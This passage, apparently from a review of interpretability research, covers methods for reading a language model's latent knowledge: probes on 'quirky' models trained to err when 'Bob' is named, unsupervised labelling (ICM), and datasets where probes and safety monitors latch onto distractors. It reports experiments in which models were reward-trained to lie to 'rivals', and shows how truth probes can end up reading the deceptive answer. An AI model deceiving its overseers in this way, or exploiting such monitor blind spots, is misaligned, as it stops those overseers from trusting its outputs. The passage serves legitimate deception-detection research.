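A distractor in the prompt may not make the model answer wrongly. To separate truth from output, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make specific errors on cue. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was right when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a fixed rule when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a result only when its first digit is one too high. On questions about capitals, he accepts the most populous city in a region, so he would say that Seattle is the capital of Washington.

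A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two match. On Bob's prompts they differ. For the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{floor}}{\mathrm{ceiling} - \mathrm{floor}}.$$

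The floor, 0.53 on average, is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained to give Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. The AUROCs in the table follow from these two values.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% | 0.79 |
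| Logistic regression on the prompt's last token | Alice's easy ones | 68% | 0.76 |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| CCS | All | 15% | 0.58 |
| Top principal component | All | 36% | 0.65 |

Middle layers worked best. Probes on late layers sometimes gave Bob's answers instead of the right ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured each layer's AUROC on held-out questions of the kind used for training, and chose the earliest layer that got at least 95% of the way from guessing (0.5) to the best layer's score. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for example, the chosen layer must reach at least 0.88.

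The late layers still contained information about the truth. A last-layer probe trained with correct answers on Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The late-layer probes that failed had therefore learned to detect something other than the truth.

A CCS probe that did well on Alice's easy questions almost always did well on Bob's hard ones, whereas labelled probes sometimes switched to Bob's answers. But CCS was less accurate to begin with, and training it on all the questions made it much worse. This weakens the defence that users of CCS can simply include the questions they care about in the training data. The drop may have happened because, once both names appear in the training data, the right answer and the model's answer become two different yes-no properties, and either one satisfies the CCS loss.

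CCS was also sensitive to the wording of the questions. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with one wording per dataset and nothing with a mixture of ten or more. When every wording ended with the same question about factual correctness, it recovered 52%.

Mallen and colleagues also compared layers. They trained a truth probe on each one, joined the probes' outputs into one list per question, and measured how unusual each list was compared with those for Alice's easy questions. The method requires no examples of Bob's behaviour. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94 using labelled probes and 0.90 using CCS probes. It did noticeably worse on the three datasets where the model had hardly learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it responded to the change in behaviour and not only to the name "Bob".

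It's unclear how far these results extend to a model that learns to deceive in some other way. Bob's errors follow simple rules, and a short fine-tuning run may leave the model's underlying knowledge mostly intact. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of a small set of added ones lowered the average share recovered only slightly, from 56% to 53%.

### From hidden states to labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, do not use a probe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels every claim in a dataset "True" or "False" and evaluates the labels as a set.

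The first part of the score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing the other labelled claims in its prompt:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. If the model gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.32. If it gives each 0.6, the sum is −1.53. A high score means that the labels seem to follow one rule that the model recognises.

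Labelling everything "True" would also be very predictable, so the method subtracts the number of contradictions, $I(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D).$$

The setting $\alpha$ balances the two parts. The contradictions come from simple rules. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. These rules resemble negation consistency, but they constrain the labels and don't involve any direction in the hidden states.

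There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then repeatedly picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then repairs any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that raises the score. ICM keeps the new set if its score is higher. Otherwise, it keeps the set with a probability that is smaller for larger drops in score and shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting some lower-scoring sets early on helps the search escape a poor start.

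Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned or prompted models with the resulting labels. For checking GSM8K solutions, this matched training on the true labels. On TruthfulQA, the 70B Llama model also matched it, but the 8B model did somewhat worse. In guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with true labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human preference labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

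These results are much better than those of CCS, but ICM still depends on which concept is easiest for the model to apply. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the prompt or the model's concept of a good poem favoured mentions of the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of this dependence, treating the pretrained model as a prior over possible behaviours, so that the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under that prior.

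The shortest description is not necessarily the true one, because the labels of a coherent but mistaken person would also score well. ICM steers towards truth mainly by ending each prompt with "I think this Claim is". Whether that wording is enough depends on what else stands out in the data.

### Datasets closer to real use

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Earlier datasets mostly had equal numbers of right and wrong examples, a definite answer to every question, and no feature more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack these properties.

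Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and the top principal component on Llama 3.1 models, with random probes as a baseline and probes trained on the task's own labels as a ceiling. They also tested a probe trained on an easy task (comparing numbers), hoping it would transfer to harder ones. Another method, bootstrapped prompting, repeatedly puts the model's own answers back into the prompt as solved examples. It produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation, but they did not test ICM itself. The table summarises the results for all of these except the baseline and ceiling.

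| Dataset | What makes it difficult | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions with an added feature | In each pair, a professor's opinion, odd punctuation or a changed tense marks one solution at random | Most methods lose over 10 points of accuracy with the professor, but under 5 with punctuation and under 2 with tense |
| LIAR, statements from politics | Political leaning is unrelated to accuracy | Asked about factual accuracy, every method follows political leaning more closely |
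| Civil Comments, from news sites | Toxicity competes with sexual explicitness | Asked about explicitness, all but bootstrapped prompting match toxicity about as well or better |
| GSM8K with uneven training data | Between 0% and 100% of the training solutions are right | CCS and the principal component hold up when all are wrong, but get much worse when all are right |
| Ctrl-Z, sequences of computer commands | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe | At 99% and 100%, only the easy-task probe exceeds an AUROC of 0.75 |
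| GSM8K mixed with political opinions | The opinions have no right answer | The methods are about as confident about opinions as about mathematics |

The failures on LIAR and Civil Comments are the most worrying because the distractors occur naturally in the data. The prompt stated which property to judge, but the probes still found the more prominent one. Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose both the sign of each unsupervised probe and the layer where CCS works best on plain GSM8K. A user without labels could do neither, so performance in practice may be worse.

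Cluster normalisation did not help much with the professor's opinion, for either CCS or the principal component. One reason may be that "Banana" and "Shed" give obvious clusters, whereas it is harder to tell which of two solutions a professor's number supports. The clusters may instead have formed around the subjects of the problems, but Canavan and colleagues didn't report what the clusters contained.

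The results on unbalanced training data are more mixed. Probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as those trained on balanced data, even though subtracting the means should have removed the truth signal. Some wrong solutions may be more obviously wrong than others, which would leave variation along the truth direction after the subtraction. The result is also compatible with the drop in CCS accuracy on unbalanced film reviews, because a constant shift in the scores can change accuracy but not AUROC.

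The Ctrl-Z dataset more closely resembles the rare dangers a safety monitor has to catch. The easy-task probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. CCS could reach 0.75 with the 8B model on balanced data. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Canavan and colleagues attribute the poor results, even on balanced data, to prominent but irrelevant features such as length. A detector could also gain accuracy by recognising a weaker model's style, because that model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

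For the mixture of mathematics and opinions, Canavan and colleagues measure relative confidence, the share of the variance in the combined scores that comes from variation within mathematics:

$$R = \frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

Here $G$ and $P$ are the scores on GSM8K and on political opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their means. Ideally, every opinion gets the same intermediate score and $R$ is 1. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, $R$ is 0.5. No unsupervised or easy-task method reached an $R$ of 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on GSM8K.

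$R$ can be low because a probe is overconfident or because it has learned to tell mathematics from politics, which separates the means. For example, if both variances are 1 and the means are 4 apart, $R$ is only 0.1. CCS learned to distinguish the two subjects, while bootstrapped prompting was overconfident, since it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

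Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines many probes, in case one tracks truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. They used 128 or 256 random directions or principal components as probes and added them to a group one at a time. Each probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the training examples, and negatively otherwise.

The second remedy adds labels from the easy task. One version trains a single probe using the CCS loss on the hard questions plus an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. Another version combines the two remedies by weighting each probe in a group according to how well it does on the easy task. A probe with an easy-task AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

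Methods using groups of principal components were the only ones that tracked factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on LIAR. They did not have similar success on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and opinions, the version weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematics poorly. No combination worked reliably across the datasets.

Neither remedy removes the underlying ambiguity. If most probes respond to the professor's opinion, a vote among them will favour that opinion. Easy labels may not expose these probes, because a set of number comparisons doesn't mention professors or political parties. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check them against.

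### When one set of labels has two meanings

Labels don't help a probe find truth if other features fit the training examples equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 in every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a fixed letter.

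Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely in every rival trial. A logistic regression probe trained to read the secret bit in ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states.

In ally trials, the secret bit always matches the answer that the game prescribes, so training a probe to read one is the same calculation as training it to read the other. Changing the loss wouldn't settle which one the probe reads, because the labels would still be identical. In rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so the two AUROCs add up to one, and a score of 0.006 for the bit is a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The choice of training data made the difference because training on rival trials with truth labels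 rules out a probe that reads the prescribed answer.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe had about 350. But more ally trials would not have separated the two labels. The table shows last-layer results for models trained with rewards on the same game.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
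|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the probes trained on ally trials mostly read the bit correctly, so ambiguous labels don't always produce a reversed probe. The result depends on chance features of the model and the fit. In a version that prompted Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Testing the probes on more truthful examples would not have revealed this difference.

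The reversal appeared only in later layers. In earlier layers, the ally-trained probes for the deceptive reward-trained models in the table could also reach 1.000, which fits the advantage of middle layers in the quirky models.

The perfect scores are less impressive because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may simply read a stored copy. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B then did no better than guessing through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying unlikely. However, the model was instructed to deceive and did so in only some of the rival trials. Jayabahu's attempts to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred bit all failed.

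A probe can also read a bit that does not influence the model's answer. When Jayabahu pushed the hidden states of the deceptive Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone. Adding unlabelled examples to CCS would not replace them, because the secret bit and the prescribed answer both satisfy negation consistency.
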